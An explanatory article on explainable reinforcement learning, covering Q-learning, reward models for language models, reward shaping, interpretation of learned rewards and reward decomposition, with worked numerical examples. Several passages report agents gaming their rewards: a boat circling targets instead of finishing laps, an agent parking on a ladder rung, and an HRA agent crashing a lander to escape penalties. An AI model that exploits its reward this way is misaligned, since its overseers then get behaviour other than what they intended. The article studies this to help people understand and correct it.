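# Explaining why a reinforcement learning agent acts as it does: what its reward function reveals, and how agents can be trained to give their reasons

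## Rewards, policies and the reasons for an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers have used it to build Go and Atari players that beat people, to control robots and simulated cars and, more recently, to shape how language models answer. The result is usually a neural network that picks good actions but keeps no record of why they are good. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to supply those reasons. The field has grown quickly but has not settled its terms. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviewed over 250 papers and found no agreed way of sorting them.

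### How reward becomes a policy

The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, which Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, set out as follows. At each time step the agent observes a state s (for a self-driving car, the positions and speeds of everything nearby) and takes an action a (steer, brake, accelerate). The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the step a number. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

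G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

The discount factor alone can decide a choice. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone with two paths. The upper path ends at a treasure chest worth 4 points, and the lower path has four coins worth 1 point each. Both paths total 4 points before discounting. With γ = 0.95, the chest counts for only 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26 because it comes last, while the coins add up to 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52, so the drone does better on the lower path. Someone who sees only these two values cannot tell that one path leads to a single large reward and the other to several small ones.

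Value-based training learns Q-values, and the trained policy is to take whichever action has the highest Q-value. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and tries out actions, recording the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′ at each step. From each record the algorithm computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. It then moves the old estimate Q(s, a) slightly towards the target. Over many repetitions, a crash lowers the value of the action just before it, then of the action before that. The deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates. It stores past steps in a buffer and trains on samples from it, minimising the squared difference between target and estimate.

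Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, the agent acts on those probabilities for a while, and the algorithm then makes each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. The update follows the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a), where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that raises the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking it. Raw returns are noisy, so algorithms commonly subtract a baseline, the average return from that state. The remainder, called the advantage, is positive for actions that did better than average. A second network, the critic, often estimates the baseline. The policy can run without the critic, so an agent trained this way may be deployed without any value estimates.

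A language model fits the same scheme if the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or fragment of a word. No formula can score how helpful an answer is, so one solution is to learn the reward from human judgments. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a number so that the difference between two numbers predicts which answer people will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method raises the probability of answers that scored well, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward function is therefore a large neural network, which nobody can read the way they would read a formula.

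Tasks with checkable answers do not need a reward model. A program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. This rule can be written in one line, but it reveals little about how the model reaches its answers, because every route to the right answer earns the same reward, including a lucky guess. In the basic version of the method, the reward does not depend on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.

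### What "why" can ask

A self-driving car's reward function and Q-values may not show whether it swerved to reach its destination sooner or to avoid an obstacle. Suppose the reward is 10 for arriving and −100 for a crash, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the Q-values are 8.1 for swerving and 6.6 for going straight. The car would have these Q-values if it could reach its destination in two steps by swerving and four by going straight, since 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 and 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6. It would also have them if both lanes took two steps but going straight carried a 1.4 per cent chance of an immediate crash, which would lower the Q-value for going straight from 8.1 to about 6.6.

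*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) describes a similar case. Its method scores a vehicle's intentions against a list of hypothesised desires. In one scene, the method gives the car an intention to change lanes to the right, with a middling score of 0.589 (lane keeping gets 0.993 in another scene), but the car brakes. The paper makes the sensible guess that braking probably served a desire missing from the list, such as avoiding an obstacle. Similarly, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an autonomous taxi that takes a longer route, which the passenger understands only after learning that the taxi is going to pick up somebody else.

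Explaining an agent's action is difficult partly because "why did it swerve?" combines three questions, and the methods for answering them have little in common.

Often the person wants to know what the agent expected the action to achieve. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, built their method around this question, and cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that around 70 per cent of everyday explanations appeal to intent. In a value-based agent, "expected" can have a definite meaning, because a Q-value is a forecast of reward and one can ask which future states the forecast rests on. The agent need not picture those states. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, say that a standard agent does not reason explicitly about its future and has at most learned that one action ranks above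 another.

An engineer looking for a fault may care more about which training experience made swerving likely. The car may have clipped parked vans thousands of times in simulation, or it may never have clipped one, and swerving just happened to come before good outcomes. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, count influential training data among the things an explanation may have to cover. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that delayed reward makes this influence hard to trace, because learning passes the credit for an outcome back to earlier states and actions, so an important action may have earned no reward of its own.

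The question can also be about which inputs and internal computations in the network produced the steering command at that instant. Much early work answered part of this with tools borrowed from image classification, such as a heat map over the camera image that marks the pixels with the most influence on the decision. An engineer who sees a bright patch over a crate in the road learns that the crate mattered, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, a limit that Baier and colleagues stress. The car may have been steering round the crate or using it as a landmark for its exit.

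Older distinctions partly overlap with these. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. Explaining an action by the agent's training history or by its network's mechanism answers "how come?". The biologist Niko Tinbergen's questions about animal behaviour, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies to machines, also separate development from mechanism. The question about function, however, concerns a machine's purpose or consequences, not the agent's predictions. For example, a car's swerving may keep cyclists safe even though cyclists play no part in its values.

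People who ask why something happened usually also have an unspoken alternative in mind, and want to know why that didn't happen instead. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls this alternative the foil. "There was a crate in the lane" explains why a car swerved rather than drove on, but not why it swerved rather than braked, since the crate is a reason to do either.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

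An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the action, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for distinguishing the two properties, because a method's explanations can have either without the other. Its example is a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. The generator learns to write what people find fitting, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to the computation they describe. A car with such a generator might report "I moved over to avoid the cyclist" after every swerve near a cyclist, including the swerves it made to reach an exit. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's reasoning.

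Fluent language models have made the problem more pressing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. An explanation can also be faithful when the decision is wrong. If a car swerves at a shadow because its network classed the shadow as an obstacle, "obstacle ahead" faithfully reports the reason for swerving, even though there was no obstacle. A justification, in the definition that Miller uses, gives grounds for thinking a decision good and need not describe how the system reached it.

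No one can look up what produced an action in a network with millions of weights, so the definition of faithfulness needs a test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether reading an explanation makes someone better at predicting what the model does when the input changes slightly. If the car swerved because of the cyclist, it should stay in its lane when the cyclist is absent and everything else is the same. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation leaves something out because it is shorter than the process it explains, and a determined critic will always find an input where the two don't match. The useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and kind of situation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats whether an explanation helps anyone as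 a separate quality, utility.

Post-hoc explanations are made after training and change neither the agent nor the way it learned, so they suit someone who wants to leave a finished agent alone. Examples include heat maps and small decision trees that imitate a large policy. Other explanations need a change before or during training. The designer can build the policy out of parts that a person can follow, such as logical rules, add outputs to the network, or keep extra records while the agent learns. Yau and colleagues keep such records, and argue that post-hoc methods cannot in general recover the outcomes an agent intends, because different expected futures can give the same Q-value. Keeping these records changes the training procedure but not what the agent learns or how it behaves.

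Retraining does not guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified like any other. Attention weights, which indicate how much a network draws on each part of its input, were considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on this.

### The argument from reward

One could argue that most of this effort is unnecessary. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so surveys such as Saulières's describe maximising return as the agent's goal. On this view, the agent acts for the sake of reward, and the reward function is enough to explain any action. The car swerved, for example, because its designers reward it for arriving and penalise it for crashing.

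The weak point is the word "goal", which in the definition of a reinforcement learning problem describes what training is meant to achieve. A reward function is good evidence of what the designers wanted. It takes a further inference to conclude that the trained network is trying to achieve the same thing, and another to identify which part of that goal explains a particular action, such as a swerve.

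The argument needs three assumptions. The first is that a person can read the reward function. This is easy when the function gives 10 for arriving and −100 for crashing, harder when it is a weighted sum of many components, and hopeless by inspection alone when a reward model supplies the reward. The second is that someone knows what the agent expects. A reward function assigns values to outcomes but doesn't show which outcome the agent's choice rested on, which is why one reward function could fit both explanations of the swerve. The third is that the agent pursues the same reward in situations that training did not cover. A car trained only on roads where the exit was on the left may have learned to head left, and it would do so competently even on roads where the exit is elsewhere, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

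The steps that follow test these assumptions in turn, beginning with how much a person can learn from the reward function alone.

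## Reading the reward function

A reward function written by hand is usually short, and anyone who can read code can see what earns the agent points. Predicting what the agent will do to earn them is harder, because the reader has to work out which behaviour would score best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recalls a boat-racing game whose designers wanted the agent to finish laps quickly, and so gave it points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap. In an older case, an agent steering a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its destination, and learned to ride around the destination indefinitely. In both cases, the reward function explains the circling well once someone has seen it.

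A learned reward function usually has no such code to read. One could train an agent on it and watch what happens, but Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that this can be very expensive and that the result is ambiguous, because bad behavior may come from either the reward or the training. Several groups have therefore tried to examine the reward function directly.

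### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a readable reward can mislead, because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Engineers often add small rewards for progress so that the agent learns faster, a practice known as shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this without changing which policy is best. The engineer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward at every step:

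R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and Φ has to be zero wherever an episode ends.

Suppose an agent travels from A to B and then to a goal, with γ = 1. The original reward is 0 for the first step and 10 for the second. Let Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward is then 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 for the first step and 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 for the second. The total is still 10, and the agent behaves as before. But someone who read only the shaped reward would say that the agent goes to B partly for B's sake, when B is just on the way to the goal.

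The table adds a step from B back to A and compares potential shaping with a plain bonus of 5 each time the agent reaches B.

| Step | Original reward | Potential shaping, Φ(B) = 5 | Plain bonus at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B to goal | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the agent can walk back and forth between A and B, collecting 5 points per round trip until the episode ends, much like the boat. With potential shaping, the round trip earns nothing. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. More changes are safe if the environment is known and fixed, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which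 ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that learns from the shaped reward makes the same updates as one that learns from the original reward but starts with Q-values set from the potential Φ. So the 5 at B works like a first guess about how promising B is, which the agent would otherwise have to find out.

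### Simplifying a reward before displaying it

If many rewards are equivalent, a person might as well look at the simplest one. Jenner and Gleave take any reward function a computer can evaluate, add potential shaping, and adjust Φ by gradient descent to make the result as simple as possible. They tried two measures of simplicity. One is the average size of the reward, which is small when most steps earn nothing. The other is how much the reward changes from one step to the next, which is small when the reward follows a smooth trend.

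The first measure works on the example above. The absolute values of the three rewards in the table add up to 10 for the original and 15 for the shaped version. If only Φ(B) can vary, the lowest possible total is 10, and the search would return the original reward.

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent earned 1 for reaching a particular square and 0 otherwise. They disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and each time the method recovered a reward close to the original. It did similarly well with a reward for following a diagonal path.

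Learned rewards were much harder to read. Jenner and Gleave trained some on expert demonstrations and others on comparisons between pairs of behaviour clips, with a computer in place of the human judge. On the grid, simplifying the comparison-trained reward made the goal square a little more visible, but the result was still noisy, and the reward learned from demonstrations was even further from the true one. The method helped more in mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, though some noise remained. It had cleaned up shaped versions of the true reward in the same task, so Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned reward. A display that is still messy after simplification is therefore some evidence that the reward is wrong.

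A simplified reward can also mislead someone explaining an existing agent. Equivalent rewards share the same best possible policy, but real training often falls short of it. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so an agent trained on the original reward may end up with a different policy from one trained on the simplified version. Jenner and Gleave expect this to matter most in environments where good policies are hard to find.

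### What a learned reward depends on

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, believed they were the first to try applying neural-network interpretability tools to rewards. They used saliency maps, a kind of heat map that others had applied to policies, to see which parts of an image most affected the reward. They then tested their guesses by feeding the network images they had edited by hand.

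In one test the agent had to reach a goal block, which appeared in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a small grid. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict this reward from two images, taken before and after each step. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. They guessed that it had learned a shortcut and output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if not, since the agent hides the block by covering it. The edited images supported this. With no goal block anywhere, the output was close to 1. With two blocks and the agent on top of one, it was close to 0, and with many blocks it was strongly negative.

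This is about as good as explanations of learned rewards get. Yet agents trained on the learned reward in a world with two goals did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although the explanation suggests that the learned reward should fail there. The network's outputs had all shifted downwards, but the highest still came when the agent covered a goal. To make the reward fail, Michaud and colleagues had to imagine a world with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it.

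They found something similar in Seaquest, an Atari game. The learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes when the agent earns a point, so the network could predict reward without learning much about the game. When they hid the score, the network's output became much noisier. Yet an agent trained on that noisy reward got a return of 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward with the score hidden.

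A saliency map gives weight to every change in the reward function's output, whether or not the change affects what the agent does. Multiplying all rewards by a hundred changes every output but not the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the two best states is a small change that can completely redirect the agent. A saliency map can reveal a shortcut, but someone still has to work out whether the shortcut affects behaviour.

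*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) compares stretches of behaviour instead of single images. The method takes part of an agent's path, generates an alternative path from the same starting state, and shows the average reward for each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves gets +2, so a person might guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane. The method searches for alternatives that score well on six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similarity to the original path and shortness.

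Wehner and colleagues tested these explanations on a neural network that stood in for a human. They trained it on 800 pairs of paths from a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights a fire, and then had it predict the rewards of new paths. Its predictions were far better than those of a network trained on randomly generated alternatives, but their correlation with the actual rewards did not exceed 0.60. The network received 46 hand-picked features of each path and would learn differently from a person, so it is still unknown whether the explanations help people.

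### Reward models for language

Newer work is mostly about the reward models that score answers during language-model training. Their inputs are sentences, which are easy to edit, but there are too many possible answers to check them all.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, got round this by allowing only one-token answers, a token being a word or a fragment of one. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, which ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The smallest model gave "LOVE" 4.56 and "pathologist" −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. The rankings differed a great deal between models, even those from the same developer, and changed with the wording of the question. Several models also gave low scores to words for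 identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful text. One-word answers are unlike normal use, although Christian and colleagues found similar biases in longer sequences. Their results make it risky to explain a language model's behaviour by what reward models generally score highly, without knowing which one its developers used.

Other methods compare two full answers to explain why one scored higher. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) does this by rewriting the answers and checking whether the preference flips. If removing the polite tone flips it, for example, tone probably mattered. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that such methods depend on a list of attributes chosen in advance, and so cannot find preferences for attributes that aren't on the list.

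He and colleagues instead train a language model, the explainer, to propose the reasons. It reads the two answers and names specific behaviours that might explain the difference in their scores. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers its score. They then train the explainer to prefer proposals that pass. For one of the three reward models they studied, about 48 per cent of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, and 21 per cent for the contrastive method.

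So even the best explainer was wrong, or at least unconfirmed, more than half the time. The tests are imperfect too, since adding an example to an answer also makes it longer, and the score may have risen because of the length rather than the example. Still, each explanation makes a claim about the reward model that someone can check, unlike a summary that only sounds plausible.

Looking inside the reward model does not remove the need for such checks. In many reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer, and those numbers are totals of what each earlier part of the network added, so the score can be split into contributions from each part. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) did this for two open reward models, then swapped each part's activity between the preferred and the rejected answer to see how much the score changed. In one comparison, a block in the last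 layer contributed the most, 5.6 points, but swapping its activity had almost no effect. Swapping the activity of a block in the first layer, whose contribution was unremarkable, changed the score by about 30 points. Across the comparisons, the size of a part's contribution did not predict the effect of swapping its activity.

The evidence is thin, with only one pair of answers per model in each of three categories, but there is good reason to expect the result, because later parts of a network can compensate when one of them changes, whereas everything downstream depends on the first layers. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build a reward model that computes its score from features meant to be individually understandable. The features therefore determine the score, but people still need to check their labels for the features.

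Examining rewards helped OpenAI investigate why its production models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how engineers compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. A reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins.

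The reward explains how the habit started. But goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy personality, where that reward never applied. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones, perhaps helped by later training on the model's own outputs. Someone who looked only at the rewards for ordinary answers would not have found out why goblins appeared in them.

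### Rewards that treat means as ends

Learned rewards can also be systematically wrong. Suppose a person compares two clips of a game, one in which the agent gets halfway to a key and one in which it wanders about. The person prefers the first clip because the agent is now likely to get the key. The usual learning method assumes that people judge only the reward earned within each clip, so it treats being halfway there as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, this method learns each state's value (the reward expected from that state on) instead of its reward.

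They use a world with three states to show how much damage this can do. In the common state the agent earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. The agent then reaches a halfway state, where it loses 1 point per step and can move on to an end state worth M points. After that it returns to the common state.

Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one in the halfway state and one in the end state, so it earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for the halfway state. Under the learned reward, moving on earns 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the halfway state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any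 learned reward above about 0.99 for the halfway state would have the same effect, even though the end state is worth 100.

The 5 in this example looks the same as the 5 at B in the earlier table, but potential shaping subtracts the 5 at B when the agent leaves and, with γ = 1, adds nothing while it stays. One can therefore check a suspicious reward for an intermediate state by working out what the agent would earn by waiting there, or by leaving and coming back. If the agent can keep collecting the reward, the intermediate state has become a goal in itself.

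Marklund and colleagues describe a real agent that did this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Trained on a learned reward, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward explains this behavior better than the designers' goal does, because the agent was already getting what it had been trained to get. An observer who knew only the designers' goal might have said that the agent was on its way to the key. It is unclear how common the problem is, since the theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect it where the real goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

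### From the reward to a single action

Michaud and colleagues quote a passage by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. Michaud and colleagues take this as a reason to study rewards, which may stay fairly simple as policies become more complicated. But if the visitor asks why his friend turned left at the last junction, "to get to the airport" doesn't explain much. He would need to know where the other roads led and what traffic his friend expected.

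The same goes for the agent at A. Suppose it could also reach the goal through C, but it goes through B. Anyone can read its reward function, which gives 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, but the reward is the same for both routes. The agent may have learned that it often gets stuck at C, or it may hardly ever have tried C during training. If it learned Q-values, they will at least show how much better it expects to do by going through B.

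## Explaining a choice by the parts of the reward

The swerving car's Q-values, 8.1 for swerving and 6.6 for going straight, fitted two different situations. If the car forecasts its arrival rewards separately from its crash penalties, the two no longer look the same:

| Situation | Swerve: arrival | Swerve: crash | Straight: arrival | Straight: crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving is quicker | 8.1 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |
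| Going straight risks a crash | 8.1 | 0 | 8.0 | −1.4 |

In the first situation, the whole advantage of swerving comes from arriving sooner. In the second, nearly all of it comes from avoiding the crash penalty, and the remaining 0.1 arises because a crashed car never arrives.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) developed reward decomposition as a way to explain an agent's actions. They point out that many reward functions are already sums. An agent that learned the video game Dota 2, for example, had a reward with more than ten parts, including kills, deaths and net worth. Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate instead of adding them together before the agent receives them, as ordinary training does.

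### One Q-function for each part

The designer first names the components and has the environment return a separate reward R_c for each component c. The overall reward is still their sum. The agent then learns one Q-function per component, where Q_c(s, a) is the return it expects from component c alone if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The components add up to the ordinary Q-value:

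Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent picks the action with the highest total, as before. To explain why it chose action a₁ over action a₂, one subtracts the component values:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason for a₂. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full list of differences a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. The person asking chooses the foil, a₂.

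### What each part assumes about the next action

The difficult step is learning the component values. The value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so each component needs an assumption about the next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a rule they call decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. After each step, it finds the action a⁺ that is best overall in the next state s′, and then updates every component for that same action:

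a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ Q_c(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

Here r_c is the reward just received for component c. The crash component therefore learns to predict the penalties for a car trained to reach its destination as well as to avoid crashes.

An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), updates each component's value towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′), as if the agent would always choose the best action for that component. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues introduced it in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to speed up learning, and it reached above-human performance in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They acknowledge that acting on the summed values does not, in general, give the best policy. This may be acceptable when the goal is faster learning, but it makes the component values unreliable as explanations.

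*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of this problem. An agent can collect one of two rewards, which ends the episode, or stay where it is. Suppose each reward is worth 10 and γ = 0.9. HRA calculates each component's value as if the agent will collect that component's reward next, so staying is worth 9 to each component. The total for staying is therefore 18, compared with 10 for collecting either reward, and the agent stays forever. The bar chart would show the agent waiting for two rewards, although it can collect only one and never does.

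Under drQ, both components have to assume the same next action. If that action is collecting the first reward, staying is worth 9 for the first component and 0 for the second. The total of 9 is less than the 10 for collecting a reward immediately, so the agent does that instead of staying.

A third rule, drSARSA, goes back to *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003). It updates every component using the action the agent actually takes next, which keeps the components consistent with each other. But some of those actions are random during training, because the agent has to explore. The values therefore describe an agent that sometimes acts randomly, even if the finished agent never does. Exploring less only partly solves this, because a comparison also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects.

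Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's component values converge to the correct ones for the best policy. The theorem assumes that the agent keeps a table of values, updates every combination of state and action infinitely often and reduces its learning rate at a suitable pace. The standard proof for Q-learning covers only the total value and does not carry over directly to the components, because their targets depend on which action currently looks best overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that, after a finite number of updates, the learning rule begins to shrink the components' errors reliably.

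The theorem does not cover neural networks, which can only approximate the table. For a deep agent, someone has to check whether the component values are accurate.

### The gold that never came

Juozapaitis and colleagues made this check in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the correct component values. It contains cliffs worth −10, gold bars worth 10, two treasures worth 1 and 15, and a monster whose penalty is 20 points in the paper's text but 2 in a caption (the result doesn't depend on it). Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA both learned the best route and almost exactly the right component values. HRA's values and behaviour were both far off.

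In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent should have moved up. Instead it moved right, hit the wall and stayed in the same cell until the episode ended. Its separate forecasts for treasure and gold showed why. The treasure forecast was similar for all four actions, but the three that did not end the episode also had a forecast of gold. The gold forecast was calculated as if the agent would go for the gold next, and the treasure forecast as if it would go for the treasure. The totals alone would have shown that the agent preferred to go right, but not that it did so because of gold it would never collect.

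The explanation was faithful in that the agent chose its action by adding up these numbers, including the false forecast of gold. But it was wrong about what would happen next, and a person who sees a tall bar for gold will probably think the agent is on its way to some gold. That reading is justified only if the component values both determined the action and are accurate forecasts. Choosing actions by the sum of the components ensures the first condition, but the second depends on the learning rule and on how well training went.

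### The shortest sufficient reason

With ten or more components, a full bar chart can be hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to account for the preference. Suppose a delivery robot goes right instead of left, with these component values:

| Component | Right | Left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 0 |
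| Damage | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Bonus | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Priority | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Energy | −8 | −3 | −5 |
| Delay | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The disadvantages of going right are energy and delay, which sum to 6. The first half of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that sums to more than 6. One finds it by adding the advantages from largest to smallest. Damage alone gives 4, which is too little, and damage plus bonus gives 7, which is enough.

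The second half shows why both advantages are necessary. Without the bonus, the smaller of the two, only 4 would remain. The smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than 4 is energy alone, at 5. The explanation is that the robot went right because it expected less damage and a bonus, which together outweighed the extra energy. Priority and delay are too small to matter. Delivery has the largest values in the table but is left out because the robot expects to make the delivery either way.

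If an action is better in some respects and worse in none, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets of reasons empty, since there is no trade-off to explain. If every reason is needed, the explanation is no shorter than the bar chart.

One can test such an explanation by changing the component weights. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes agents whose component values are multiplied by weights that a designer can adjust after training. If the robot's bonus had a weight of zero, going right would be worth −1 and going left would still be worth 0, so the robot would go left. This confirms that the bonus mattered to the present choice, but it does not show what a robot trained without a bonus would do, because that robot would learn a different policy and forecast different damage and energy use.

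### When shaping rewards decide

Juozapaitis and colleagues ran their second test on Lunar Lander, in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The reward is 100 for a safe landing and −100 for a crash, with small penalties for using fuel. It also includes shaping rewards for staying upright, touching the ground with the legs, getting closer to the pad and keeping the speed down. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land safely. HRA got worse with training and favored crashing, apparently because a quick crash avoided further penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

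When the successful agents fired the main engine near the pad, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of speed and distance to the pad, although one would expect avoiding a crash to matter most there. The rewards for landing and crashing hardly affected the decision, either there or at most other points. So an engineer who explained the landing by the 100 points at the end would have been wrong about what drove the individual actions.

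With exact potential shaping, the shaping rewards that follow a state s add up to −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. In the earlier example with Φ(B) = 5, going straight from B to the goal gives −5. Going back to A first gives −5 + 5 − 5, which is also −5. The shaping components should therefore cancel in any comparison of two actions. If they dominate the comparison, either the shaping was not exact potential shaping or the agent's estimates were inaccurate.

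The estimates can be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that HRA predicted large positive values for components that could only give penalties. They traced this to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. Without a separate estimate for each component, nobody would have had an obvious reason to suspect a mistake.

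*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a critic together. The critic has a separate output for each component of the reward. The simplest version performed worse than an ordinary agent, because learning many values is harder than learning one. After two changes to the training, it matched or slightly exceeded the ordinary agent on average across eight environments.

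These agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push with each leg, so there is no obvious second action to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues instead calculate each component's influence by removing it from the total and measuring how much this changes the direction in which training would adjust the action. The influence is therefore how steeply the component's value changes as the action changes. A component whose value is the same for every action has no influence, even if that value is large, as with the robot's delivery reward.

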